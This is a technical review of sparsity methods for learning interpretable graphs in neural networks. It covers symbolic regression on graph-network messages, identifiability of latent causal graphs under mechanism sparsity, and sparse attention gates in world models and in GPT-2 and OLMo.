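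The error in predicted accelerations did not reveal this. Of the four versions, L1 had the lowest or joint lowest test error on nine of the twelve datasets, including charges in three dimensions, where its messages had an R² of 0.002.

Ranking message components by how much they vary can also mislead, because the node function can multiply a small message back up, and the weight penalty of 10⁻⁸ does little to prevent this. A component that varies little can therefore still have a large effect on the prediction. Ablating each component in turn would directly measure how much the prediction depends on it.

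### From messages to equations

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Cranmer and colleagues used a program called Eureqa, which randomly changes a population of formulas and keeps those that are accurate and short. They used it to find a formula for the message component that varied most, given the masses, the charges, the displacements Δx, Δy and Δz, and the distance r.

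The program returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and they chose the one with the largest drop in log error per added unit of complexity. For the 1/r law in the plane, with a bottleneck network, part of the list was:

| Formula for the message component | Complexity | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 |
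| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

The step to complexity 16 lowers the log error by 0.84 per unit of complexity, and the next step lowers it by only 0.05, so the rule selects the third formula. That formula has the right form, because a force of size 1/r along the line between two particles has components Δx/r² and Δy/r².

For the L1 network trained on springs in the plane, the result was

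1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

which is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), one component of a spring force with a rest length of 1. The formula for the force that switches off has the correct threshold, r > 2, and grows as r² beyond it. This agrees with the force in their main text but not with the potential in their appendix, which implies growth as r − 1, so it is hard to tell whether this one is a success.

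Across the eight cases in the R² table, the search recovered the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six L1 networks, four KL networks and no standard ones. Both L1 failures were on charges. The KL count depends on the search program. The table was made with PySR, which is newer than Eureqa, and it lists the KL network for springs in three dimensions as a success. The paper's example from Eureqa for that case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, is listed as a failure.

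The network makes the search for formulas easier by splitting it into smaller problems. If the edge function and the node function each had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would involve 10¹⁸ combinations, while fitting them one after the other would involve only two billion candidates. Eureqa found nothing meaningful when Cranmer and colleagues gave it the raw data for six particles.

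### Dark matter

They also applied the L1 network to a problem without a known answer. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter), the network predicted the density around each halo from the halos nearby. The messages were clearly sparse, with one component having a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 below 10⁻⁸.

Symbolic regression on that component and on the node function gave a formula for the density around halo i,

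C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ is the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is mass, d is distance, and the Cs are constants. After refitting the constants to the data, the formula had a mean error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Cranmer and colleagues describe the sum as falling with distance, but the fitted C₇ is 20.3, which makes the fall almost a cutoff. A neighbour at 80% of the cutoff distance counts for 99% of its full weight, and one at 120% counts for about 2%. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a radius, but fixes that radius at 20 units, so part of the gain may simply come from fitting the radius.

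In a second test, they trained without the densest 20% of halos. On the excluded halos, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089, though the network had the lower error on the training data (0.063 against 0.081). They present this as the formula generalising better than the network it came from, which is useful for cosmology. But it also means that the two compute different things for dense halos, so the formula does not describe the network faithfully there.

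### The SymTorch re-run

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) present a software library that fits formulas to parts of a trained network, and use it to repeat the particle experiments. This is not an independent replication, because Cranmer led the original work and they used its simulation code. They tested four laws, all in two dimensions with four particles, and gave both functions three hidden layers instead of two.

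They also added a pruning version, which starts with 100 message components and gradually zeroes those that vary least over the first 65% of training, until two remain. The table gives the mean absolute error in acceleration, followed by how many of the two leading message components yielded a formula of the right form.

| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
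| Charge | 18.20 (0) | 19.12 (2) | 18.06 (1) | 39.80 (0) | 19.40 (2) |
| 1/r | 0.26 (1) | 0.25 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 15.40 (0) | 0.28 (2) |
| 1/r² | 24.07 (1) | 25.25 (2) | 21.67 (1) | 57.80 (2) | 23.77 (2) |
| Spring | 0.24 (2) | 0.16 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 7.29 (2) | 0.23 (2) |

The bottleneck and pruning versions succeed in all eight cases, and L1 succeeds in six. L1 again has trouble with charges, and now also with 1/r², where it had the lowest error of all five versions. The KL network for 1/r² has by far the highest error in its row but still yields two correct formulas.

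Some of the formulas counted as successes do not fully match the true force law. For springs, both formulas from the standard network contain only Δy, so together they omit half of the force. For 1/r², one formula from the L1 network is m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³, which includes a constant that is not in the law.

In SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, the user enters the number of components to keep, and the program selects only which ones. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' claim that pruning discovers the right dimension automatically, with no advance knowledge of it. The demo keeps two components, which are roughly multiples of each other. One would be enough, because the network predicts a single number as a linear function of them. L1 is the version meant to find the number automatically. The pruning results do show that two components suffice for these force laws, since the errors stay close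 to those of the standard network with 100.

The re-run also raised a problem for the claim that messages are forces. Gravity depends on both masses, but the formulas recovered for 1/r and 1/r² contain only the sender's mass, m₂. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can compute the acceleration directly and the node function can then pass on the sum, which gives identical predictions. The original proof allows this, because its linear transformation may depend on the receiver's properties. The 2020 formulas also lack the receiver's mass. A message without that mass could hardly have an R² of 1.000 with a force proportional to it, so the original fits were probably to the force per unit of receiver mass, which the 2019 paper calls the true force.

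### What the architecture contributes

Much of the result comes from the network's design rather than the penalty. The bottleneck networks, which have no penalty on their messages, recovered every force law in both studies. They succeeded because each message depends on only two particles, the network adds the messages, and each message has as many components as the force. The proof uses the addition at every step. If the real force between two particles depended on the position of a third, no message computed from the pair alone could equal it.

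Changing the architecture can even fix a case where L1 failed. Cranmer and colleagues built another network, whose messages are single numbers that add up to the system's total energy, from which the network derives the motion. For charges, symbolic regression recovered the correct energy, proportional to q₁q₂/r, without help from sparsity. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026), a later method for fluid-like systems, also restricts messages to one or two components by hand. L1 is mainly useful when nobody knows the right message width, as with the halos, but in that case nobody can check the messages against a true force either.

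Tan and colleagues warn that without such constraints, a network may split one relationship across several components. They cite a 2025 study by Vafa and others in which transformers trained on planetary motion predicted orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of which was Newton's.

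## Sparse graphs between latent variables and when they are the true ones

Cranmer and colleagues could compare their messages with a known force. Most people who train latent models can't make such a comparison, and good predictions are no substitute. An encoder can mix the factors that generated the data and the decoder can undo the mixing, so the model can predict perfectly even when none of its latents matches a real factor. A graph over these latents may describe the model correctly and still have no counterpart in the world. Whether a sparsity penalty prevents this depends on identifiability, which means that the data and the assumptions allow only one structure, up to harmless relabelling.

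### Two factors and a 45-degree rotation

Suppose two hidden factors each depend only on their own past:

z₁(t) = 0.9·z₁(t−1) + noise

z₂(t) = 0.3·z₂(t−1) + noise

The two noises are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and each observed image is an invertible function of both factors. A model might instead learn the latents u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are the same factors after a 45-degree rotation. Substituting gives

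u₁(t) = 0.6·u₁(t−1) + 0.3·u₂(t−1) + noise

u₂(t) = 0.3·u₁(t−1) + 0.6·u₂(t−1) + noise

The rotated noises are still independent with equal variance, and the decoder can rotate the latents back before it produces the image. Any sequence of images therefore has the same probability under both models, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But the first model has two edges and the second has four. The two extra edges are spurious, yet they are faithful to the second model, because changing u₂ does change that model's next value of u₁.

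A penalty on the number of edges breaks the tie in favour of the unrotated factors, which have two edges rather than four. An L1 penalty on the coefficients also favours them, because their absolute values sum to 1.2 rather than 1.8. Both results depend on the two factors having different coefficients. If both coefficients were 0.9, the rotated latents would also depend only on their own past, and each penalty would be the same for both sets of latents.

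### Mechanism sparsity

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, built a method and a theory on this preference. Their running example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball. The factors z(t) are the three horizontal positions, which nobody observes directly. The data are the images x(t) and the commands a(t) that someone sends to the robot, with

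x(t) = f(z(t)) + noise

The model assumes that the function f is smooth and invertible, so a noiseless image determines all the factors. The factors therefore cannot include velocities, which a single frame does not show, and the assumption fails when the ball rolls behind the tree. The model also assumes that, given the past, the factors at time t are independent of each other, so no factor affects another within one time step.

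One graph contains the edges from past factors to current ones, and a second contains the edges from actions to factors. In the example, every object's position depends on its own past. The tree affects the robot and the ball because they can bump into it, the robot affects the ball, and the actions affect only the robot.

The learned model is a VAE with a transition network that predicts the next latents from the past latents and actions. Like PathReg, it uses random gates, but it puts one on each possible edge instead of each weight, so the number of open gates equals the number of edges. The 2021 method penalises the expected number of open gates.

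*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with an upper limit on the expected number of edges. Training starts with every edge allowed and lowers the limit steadily over the first half of its 300,000 steps, which gives the weights time to adjust. Luo and Halabi's input selection also worked only when it started dense.

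### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the true process with a learned model that gives the same probability to every possible observation. For Gaussian latents with variance 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the predicted means vary enough, equal probabilities imply that the true factors are a linear function of the learned latents, apart from a constant. Call the matrix of this function L.
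2. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the learned transition at any past state is LᵀJL, where J is the true Jacobian at that state.
3. If J varies enough from state to state, every true edge has a matching edge in the learned graph under some relabelling of the latents.
4. If the learned graph also has no more edges than the true one, the two graphs are identical after relabelling.

"Enough" in the third step means that scaling and adding the Jacobians from different states can produce every matrix that is zero wherever the true graph has no edge. For two factors that each depend only on themselves, this takes two Jacobians that are not multiples of each other, such as one with 0.9 and 0.3 on the diagonal and another with 0.2 and 0.8. A graph with 55 edges needs 55 linearly independent Jacobians. A linear process has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it meets the condition only if its graph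 has at most one edge. The theorem therefore does not cover the rotation example, although the penalty chooses correctly there.

Even with the right graph, the latents can still be mixtures. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that the latent for factor i can contain some of factor j only if every parent of i is also a parent of j, and every child of i is also a child of j. (Parents and children here are one time step apart, and a factor that depends on its own past counts as its own parent and child.)

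In the example, no pair of objects meets both conditions, so each latent matches one object. The latents are fully disentangled, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. If the robot chases the ball, the graph gains an edge from the ball to the robot. The robot and the ball then have the same parents and the same children, so their two latents may both be mixtures of the two positions, while the tree still has its own latent. This is partial disentanglement, and the true graph determines which factors can stay mixed. Given the other conditions, full disentanglement is guaranteed if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors affect each other in both directions.

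Actions can also separate factors. The latent for factor i can contain some of factor j only if every action that affects i also affects j. The robot's commands therefore separate the robot's position from the others, but the other two latents can still mix all three positions. Three actions that each affect a different pair of factors can separate all three factors.

However, an action that affects two factors must affect them in varying proportions. If it always changes both by the same ratio, it supplies only one direction of change, but the condition needs two. Experimental interventions with unknown targets have the same problem. On data without time dependence, a single intervention that affects two factors can't satisfy the condition, but several interventions known to share the same unknown targets can.

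### Tests on simulated factors

Both papers used ten factors and a random neural network that turns them into 20 observed variables. Half of the datasets have actions but no dependence on the past, and the other half have dependence on the past but no actions.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different factor and averages the absolute correlations, using the best pairing. It reaches 1 if every latent matches a single factor. A second score, R, measures how well a linear regression on all the latents together predicts each factor. Latents that each mix several factors can have a high R and a low MCC, and older methods produced latents like these. On one dataset with actions, iVAE, a method that also uses the actions, had an R of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.61, so its latents contained almost all the information about the factors, but in mixed form.

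The 2026 paper also tests random graphs of different densities, with the edge limit set to the true number of edges. It measures graph error as the structural Hamming distance divided by the number of possible edges.

| Data and share of possible edges present | MCC without sparsity | MCC with sparsity | Graph error with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Actions, 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
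| Actions, 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Actions, 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Actions, 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Time, 10% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Time, 20% | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Time, 40% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The gains are large at moderate densities. In the first row, the learned graph is essentially perfect, but that is not enough to separate all the factors. With ten actions and a 10% chance of each edge, no action affects about 35% of the factors (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the data contain little to distinguish them from the others.

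At 90% density, sparsity does not help. The learned graph's error of 0.21 is no better than chance, since placing 90 edges at random would give an error of about 0.18, and including every edge would give only about 0.10. The theory predicts a good deal of mixing for such dense graphs, so Lachapelle and colleagues also report a score that allows for it. This score fell slightly too, from 0.81 without sparsity to 0.78 with it.

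### Choosing the number of edges

With real data, nobody knows the true number of edges. If the variability condition holds, no graph with fewer edges than the true one can match the data exactly, so a researcher could in principle find the number by lowering the limit until the fit gets worse. With limited data and imperfect training, that point may be hard to see.

Lachapelle and colleagues use unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which ranks settings higher when models with different random starting weights learn similar latents. They also reject any graph with fewer edges than latents, because UDR can otherwise select a graph that is too sparse. In the 2026 paper, UDR selected the setting with the lowest graph error on six of the eight main datasets.

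This is a good record for a method that never sees the true factors. But agreement between runs does not show that the latents are the true ones, because if the penalty favours a wrong set, every run may find it.

### L1 on the Jacobian of the transition

Whether the assumption that factors don't affect each other within one time step holds depends on how often the data is recorded. A robot that hits a ball between two video frames seems to move it instantly. *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents IDOL, a method that allows such effects. Its example is human motion, where moving one joint immediately moves the joints attached to it.

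The theorem uses a Markov network, an undirected graph in which an edge joins two variables that are still dependent once all the others are known. If a model fits the data exactly with the fewest possible edges, its network is the true one. The theorem also needs a demanding variability condition. With ten latents and 15 edges, there must be 35 values of each past latent at which certain vectors of second and third derivatives are linearly independent.

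The condition on the graph is that variables have no "intimate neighbours", as Li and colleagues call them. Variable A is an intimate neighbour of B if A is connected to B and to all of B's other neighbours. The latent for B could then contain some of A without adding an edge to the network. In a square A–B–C–D, no variable has an intimate neighbour, because the two neighbours of each corner are not connected to each other. In a triangle, every variable is an intimate neighbour of the other two. Li and colleagues include the time steps before and after the current one in the network, which gives each latent more neighbours and makes the condition easier to meet. Finding the direction of an instantaneous edge also requires that its two ends do not have identical parents in the past.

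IDOL encourages sparsity by penalising derivatives instead of counting gates, with an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of the latent transition. The rotation example shows how this can remove a spurious edge. If the latents are rotated by an angle θ from the true factors, each of the two cross derivatives has size 0.3·|sin 2θ|, and the L1 penalty is

1.2 + 0.6·|sin 2θ|

At 45 degrees this is 1.8, at 10 degrees about 1.41, and at 1 degree about 1.22. The number of edges is four at all three angles and drops to two only at exactly 0 degrees. The L1 penalty therefore gives gradient descent a slope to follow, and the spurious edges shrink as the latents turn towards the true factors. Reading off a graph still requires a threshold, as with other penalties trained by plain gradient descent.

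In *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025) also use a gradient-based sparsity constraint on latents. They want to train a model on labelled data from one source and apply it to unlabelled data from another. They argue that Granger methods go wrong on video because pixels do not cause each other. A walking person's joints determine where the leg appears in every frame, so pixels in one frame help predict pixels in the next. The joints are an unobserved common cause, like the one that produced a false edge between forecast series, so a graph over the pixels is dense and wrong. A model with latents for the joints no longer needs edges between pixels.

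The method also assumes that the latent graph is the same in both sources, as with a walking human and a walking monster that share a skeleton. The sparsity constraint is still needed to favour the unrotated latents, because rotating the latents the same way in both sources can give both the same dense graph, which also satisfies the assumption.

Cai and colleagues report better classification and forecasting across eight datasets. These results support the method for transferring predictions but don't show that its latent graph is correct, since rotated latents can predict equally well. The same applies to IDOL's results on human motion forecasting. Li and colleagues' simulations are the relevant evidence for the graph, because the true factors are known in them.

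### Testing the premises

The case for reading a sparse latent graph as the true one has four premises:

1. The true factors depend on few of one another.
2. Their influence varies enough from state to state.
3. The penalty is smallest for the graph with the fewest edges.
4. Training finds a model that fits the data exactly and has the smallest penalty.

If all four hold, the learned graph is the true one, and its latents are the true factors except where that graph permits mixing.

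**A sparse world.** If the true graph isn't sparse, the penalty can select the wrong one. Reversing the rotation example shows this. Suppose the real factors are the ones with coefficients 0.6 and 0.3, so each depends on the past of both. The same rotation now turns them into two latents that each depend only on their own past, and the penalty selects this sparser but wrong graph. Lachapelle and colleagues show more generally that any linear process with symmetric coefficients and equal, independent Gaussian noise can be rotated into latents with no edges between them.

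Arguments for sparsity often start from visible structure. Li and colleagues, for example, point out that a skeleton has few connections between joints. But Tank and colleagues' motion-capture graph had edges in both directions between the two knees, although no bone joins them.

The second premise, enough variability, rules out the false graph in the reversed example. Suppose the Jacobian has the rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) at one state, and (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) at another. The 45-degree rotation removes both cross derivatives at the first state but leaves values of 0.25 and 0.05 at the second. With enough variation, no wrong graph with fewer edges can fit the data. The method would then recover the dense graph correctly, but the latents could still be mixtures, because a dense graph lacks the sparsity that rules mixtures out.

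Nobody can check this premise directly on real data, because it concerns the hidden process. In 2021, Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured that realistic processes are complex enough to satisfy it. Their later theorem makes no assumption about the type of distribution, but it is more restrictive than the version for Gaussian latents with fixed variance. Without actions, it can't cover a process whose next state depends only on the current one, except in trivial cases, while the Gaussian version can.

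Sparsity had mixed results on datasets that deliberately broke the condition. On data with actions, it still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 and lowered the graph error from 0.80 to 0.13. On data with only time dependence, it didn't improve the MCC, and two older methods did better. It did help on another time dataset that the theorem doesn't cover, where the variance changed with the state. The condition is evidently not always necessary, but these results don't show how to tell whether sparsity will help on a new dataset that breaks it.

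**L1 as a substitute for counting.** The theorems count edges, and L1 can disagree with the count. Take two factors with equal, independent Gaussian noise and these transitions:

z₁(t) = 0.5·z₁(t−1) + noise

z₂(t) = 0.4·z₁(t−1) + 0.5·z₂(t−1) + noise

There are three edges, and the L1 penalty is 1.4. After the 45-degree rotation, the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.2 for the first latent and −0.2 and 0.3 for the second, so there are four edges, but the penalty is still 1.4. The penalty is the same at every angle, so L1 gives no reason to prefer the true factors. A process with a varying Jacobian might break this tie, but the theorems about edge counts do not guarantee it.

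The rescaling loophole also applies between latents. Unless something fixes their scale, multiplying z₁ by 100 cuts the derivative of z₂ with respect to z₁ from 0.4 to 0.004. The random gates avoid both problems because they count edges regardless of their strength.

Lachapelle and colleagues list four requirements for an exact fit. The model must be flexible enough to express the true process, the encoder must be able to express the true distribution of the latents given the data, the dataset must be large enough, and training must find the global optimum, which no practical run guarantees.

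The simulations suggest that this is a real limit. On one time dataset that meets the theorem's conditions, the graph error never fell below about 20%, and Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that estimating the graph is the bottleneck. The random time graphs at 40% density give even clearer evidence, because their structure should leave almost no mixing and the method had the true number of edges, yet the MCC was 0.82 and 27% of the possible edges were wrong. The latents still contained nearly all the information about the factors, with an R of 0.98. Without the true factors to compare against, a researcher could easily think that model had succeeded.

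## Sparse attention in world models and language models

Lachapelle and colleagues' method learns one graph for the whole dataset, which works poorly for some systems. Any two balls on a billiard table can collide, so a fixed graph must connect every pair, even though at most moments no two balls are touching. A local graph contains only the edges that matter in the current state and can change at every time step. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) introduced a world model that learns local graphs. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current one. SPARTAN is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it derives the graph's edges from its attention layers.

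### Why small attention weights are still edges

A transformer works on a list of vectors, the tokens. In a language model each token represents a piece of text, and in SPARTAN each one represents an object. In an attention layer, every token j computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and every token i computes a query qᵢ. The score of the pair is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the keys. The softmax function turns the scores of one reader into positive weights that add up to one:

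weight of j for reader i = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(scoreᵢₘ)

Token i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights form a table with a row for each receiving token and a column for each sending token. Most models have several such tables per layer, one for each attention head.

As a graph, this table connects every token to every other, because the weights come from exponentials, which are never zero. If the scores are 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.96, 0.018 and 0.018. A token with a small weight can still contribute more to the sum than one with a large weight. If the first token's value is 1 and the second's is 100, the first contributes 0.96 and the second about 1.8. Deleting all weights below a threshold could then remove the larger contribution. An L1 penalty on the weights doesn't help, because the weights in each row are positive and add up to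 one, so the penalty is constant.

### Gates, paths and an error limit

SPARTAN therefore multiplies each attention weight by a random gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate from j to i is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). PathReg also used random gates, but each network weight had its own gate probability, which was fixed after training. SPARTAN's gate probabilities depend on the current state, so the gate between two balls can close while they are far apart and open when they are about to collide.

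As in PathReg, the penalty counts paths through all the layers. Lei and colleagues multiply the tables of gates, A¹ and A², after adding the identity matrix I to each, because every token also carries its own vector forward. If token 2 reads from token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 reads from token 2 in the second, then

(A² + I)(A¹ + I) has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1)

The 1 in the third row and first column represents the path through token 2. If the same two edges occur in the opposite order, the third row is (0, 1, 1), and token 3 doesn't depend on token 1.

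The training objective minimises the expected sum of this matrix. Lei and colleagues found that setting a fixed penalty strength λ too high removed every connection, so they instead set a limit on the prediction error, equal to the error of a fully connected model. An automatic multiplier gives most of the weight to prediction until the error falls below the limit, then shifts weight to removing paths. Researchers no longer have to choose λ, but the graph now depends on the error limit. Because the limit applies to the average error, the model could lose an edge that matters only in rare states.

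A closed gate is also weaker evidence of independence than a zero weight. The gate multiplies the attention weight after the softmax, so a token behind a closed gate still counts in the denominator. Suppose two tokens have keys of length 64, so the softmax divides q·k by 8, and q·k is 6 for the first and −6 for the second. The first gate is almost certainly open, the second is almost certainly closed, and the weight on the first token is 0.82. If the second token changes so that its q·k rises to −4, its gate still has a 98% chance of being closed, but the weight on the first token falls to 0.78. The attention output can therefore change with a token whose gate stays closed. The full Jacobian of a trained model would show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

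### Edge recovery, distractors and adaptation

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three domains. Interventional Pong is the video game Pong with altered physics, such as gravity on one side of the field. CREATE is a two-dimensional simulator with balls, ladders, walls and a cannon. The third domain uses recorded traffic, with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines per scene. In the two simulated domains, the team supplied a mask for every object, and a VAE turned each masked image into a token. The latents therefore correspond to objects from the start, which avoids the identifiability problem.

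The table gives each model's prediction error, followed by the structural Hamming distance between its graph and the reference graph. The units of prediction error differ between domains.

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 / 1.51 | 246.6 / 1.17 | 0.52 / 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 / 6.37 | 265.5 / 6.29 | 0.51 / 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 / 5.42 | 277.4 / 8.77 | – |

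SPARTAN gets within one or two edges of the true graph in the simulated domains and predicts about as well as the ordinary transformer. The graph comparison gives the transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues extracted its graph using whichever attention-weight threshold came closest to the true graph. Choosing that threshold requires already knowing the true graph. The traffic result is weaker evidence because its reference graphs are human judgements, which Lei and colleagues describe as subjective.

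In the second test, Lei and colleagues used ablation to check what the models rely on. They removed every object with no true influence on the predicted one and measured how much the prediction error changed. SPARTAN's error changed considerably less than the ordinary transformer's. In traffic, earlier tests of other architectures had found changes of 25% to 38%, which training on specially augmented data had reduced to 22%, and SPARTAN's change was smaller still. The fixed-graph model was also robust in Pong, where the true edges hardly vary over time, but it did worse in CREATE.

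The third test was adaptation to new physics. During training, each altered environment has its own extra token, and the model learns which objects attend to it. To adapt the model, Lei and colleagues keep its weights fixed and search for a new token that fits five observed trajectories. SPARTAN had the lowest error both in environments it had trained on and in new combinations of them. But Lei and colleagues adapted the ordinary transformer by fine-tuning its weights, so part of SPARTAN's advantage may come from having to fit only one vector. They expect the token search to fail for completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

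### The same penalty in a state-space model

In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025) repeated the Pong experiment with a different architecture. A state-space layer, which is a kind of recurrent network, predicts how each object would move on its own, and an attention layer models the interactions between them. They trained this model and a transformer with and without the sparsity penalty. They averaged the results over eleven versions of the game's physics.

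| Model | Prediction error (×10⁻⁴) | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model with penalty | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| State-space model without penalty | 3.46 | 16.40 |
| Transformer with penalty | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| Transformer without penalty | 5.34 | 16.81 |

For the state-space model, the penalty reduced the distance from 16.40 to 1.41, and the prediction error also fell slightly. The errors alone do not indicate which of the two models had a meaningful graph.

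The unpenalised models connected every pair of objects. The distance between a complete graph and the true one is the number of edges the true graph lacks, so 16.40 mostly reflects how sparse Pong is. The complete graph is best treated as uninformative about which objects the model relies on, because nothing in the training objective rewards closing the gates, and the rest of the network can learn to ignore what comes through. For instance, the border in Pong never moves, so its value doesn't help predict the other objects.

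The third row of the table shows why the penalty should not be trusted by itself. The penalised transformer has almost the same design as SPARTAN, but its distance is 11.15, whereas Lei and colleagues reported 1.51 for SPARTAN. Petri and colleagues attribute this to differences in implementation, since SPARTAN's code was not public. The gap may also arise because the penalty gets little weight until the prediction error reaches its target. The transformer's error was almost twice that of the state-space model, so it may have spent little of its training removing edges.

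### Are the true dynamics sparse?

Pong and CREATE have sparse interactions by design. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined eight common benchmark tasks for simulated robots. The simulator is differentiable, so they could compute the true Jacobian of the next state with respect to the current state and the robot's action. They did this for a million time steps per task, using trained controllers to move the robots.

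Few entries were zero at every step. Among the state variables, four tasks had none, and the other four had 17 of 324 (a running cheetah and a walker), 30 of 256 (a swimmer) and 3 of 16 (a reaching arm). No entry for the actions was always zero. These counts are upper limits, because an entry could be non-zero in a state that the robots never visited.

Many more entries are zero some of the time. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, the Jacobian has more zeros while the object turns freely than while the finger touches it. When a robot has to catch a ball on a string, zeros are more common while the string is slack. The patterns of zeros usually last several time steps and then switch, often when contact begins or ends.

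This supports local graphs and counts against methods that assume one sparse graph for all states. The test is also harder than SPARTAN's because most of the variables are positions and velocities of parts of one connected body, where moving one joint pushes on the others. SPARTAN's tokens are separate objects that touch only occasionally. A simulator's dependencies can therefore be dense between coordinates but sparse between objects.

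Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks to predict the next state. These had far fewer near-zero derivatives than the simulator, even when the training objective included the true Jacobian. An L1 penalty on the network's Jacobian produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Penalizing only the entries that should be zero increased sparsity without harming prediction, which suggests that the plain L1 penalty worsened predictions by shrinking real dependencies. The networks' lower sparsity is unsurprising, since they had no gates and the cutoff for a zero was 10⁻⁶.

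### Few active latents instead of few edges

A world model can also be sparse in its latents. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that turns an image into latents and a predictor that computes the next latents from the current ones and an action. The encoder ends in a ReLU, which produces exact zeros. An extra training term matches the latents to a target, a symmetric distribution with its negative values set to zero. With the default target, about half of the latents should be zero at any time. This is activation sparsity, so each latent may still depend on all the others.

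The motivation comes from an extreme case in which only one latent is active. Divide a square into N cells, assign a latent to each cell, and activate the latent of the cell that contains the current position. For a given action, each cell leads to one other cell, so a matrix of zeros and ones can predict the next latent. Nonlinear motion has become linear, apart from the error of rounding to a cell. For a state with d dimensions, this error is at most

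(√d/2)·(L + 1)·N^(−1/d)

where L limits how much the dynamics can stretch distances in one step. With L = 1 and 10,000 cells, the bound is about 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.2 in four. Getting back to 0.014 in four dimensions would take about 400 million cells, so Kuang and colleagues use the theorem only as a reason to try latents with many zeros.

The transition matrix in this example is extremely sparse but doesn't show which variables depend on which. An edge from one cell to its neighbour combines horizontal and vertical position, so it can't show whether one affects the other. Activation sparsity makes the dynamics simpler to compute, which is a different goal from SPARTAN's.

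Sparse latents did help with planning in PushT, where an agent has to push a T-shaped block into place. With predictors of intermediate complexity, Kuang and colleagues' model had a success rate between 11 and 57 percentage points higher than a model with dense latents. Both models failed with the simplest predictor and did about equally well with the largest ones.

The set of active latents can also contain information about the current regime. In an environment divided into zones with different dynamics, a classifier could identify the zone from the pattern of zeros as accurately as from the full latents. Position within the environment was easier to read from the sizes of the active latents.

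The results were less reassuring on a task with a robot gripper and a cube. Changes in the set of active latents had a correlation of 0.87 with the gripper's motion and only 0.05 with contact. After the researchers added a training term that encourages the set to stay similar from one moment to the next, the correlation with motion fell to 0.40 and the correlation with contact rose to 0.61. Planning success did not change, so there was no performance reason to prefer the more interpretable pattern that the extra term produced.

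### Removing attention edges from GPT-2 and OLMo

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applied SPARTAN's gates to already trained language models. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so the original weights work unchanged. Training then continues on ordinary text, minimising the expected number of open gates across all layers while keeping the next-token prediction loss within a limit. An additional term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

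| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 |
| What training updates | all weights | low-rank additions to the weights |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In a 64-token text where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges. At 0.22%, about five remain. The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, which is nearly right. At those limits, the typical probability of the correct next token would be about 2% lower for GPT-2 and 4% lower for OLMo. The sparse OLMo also kept most of the original's benchmark performance.

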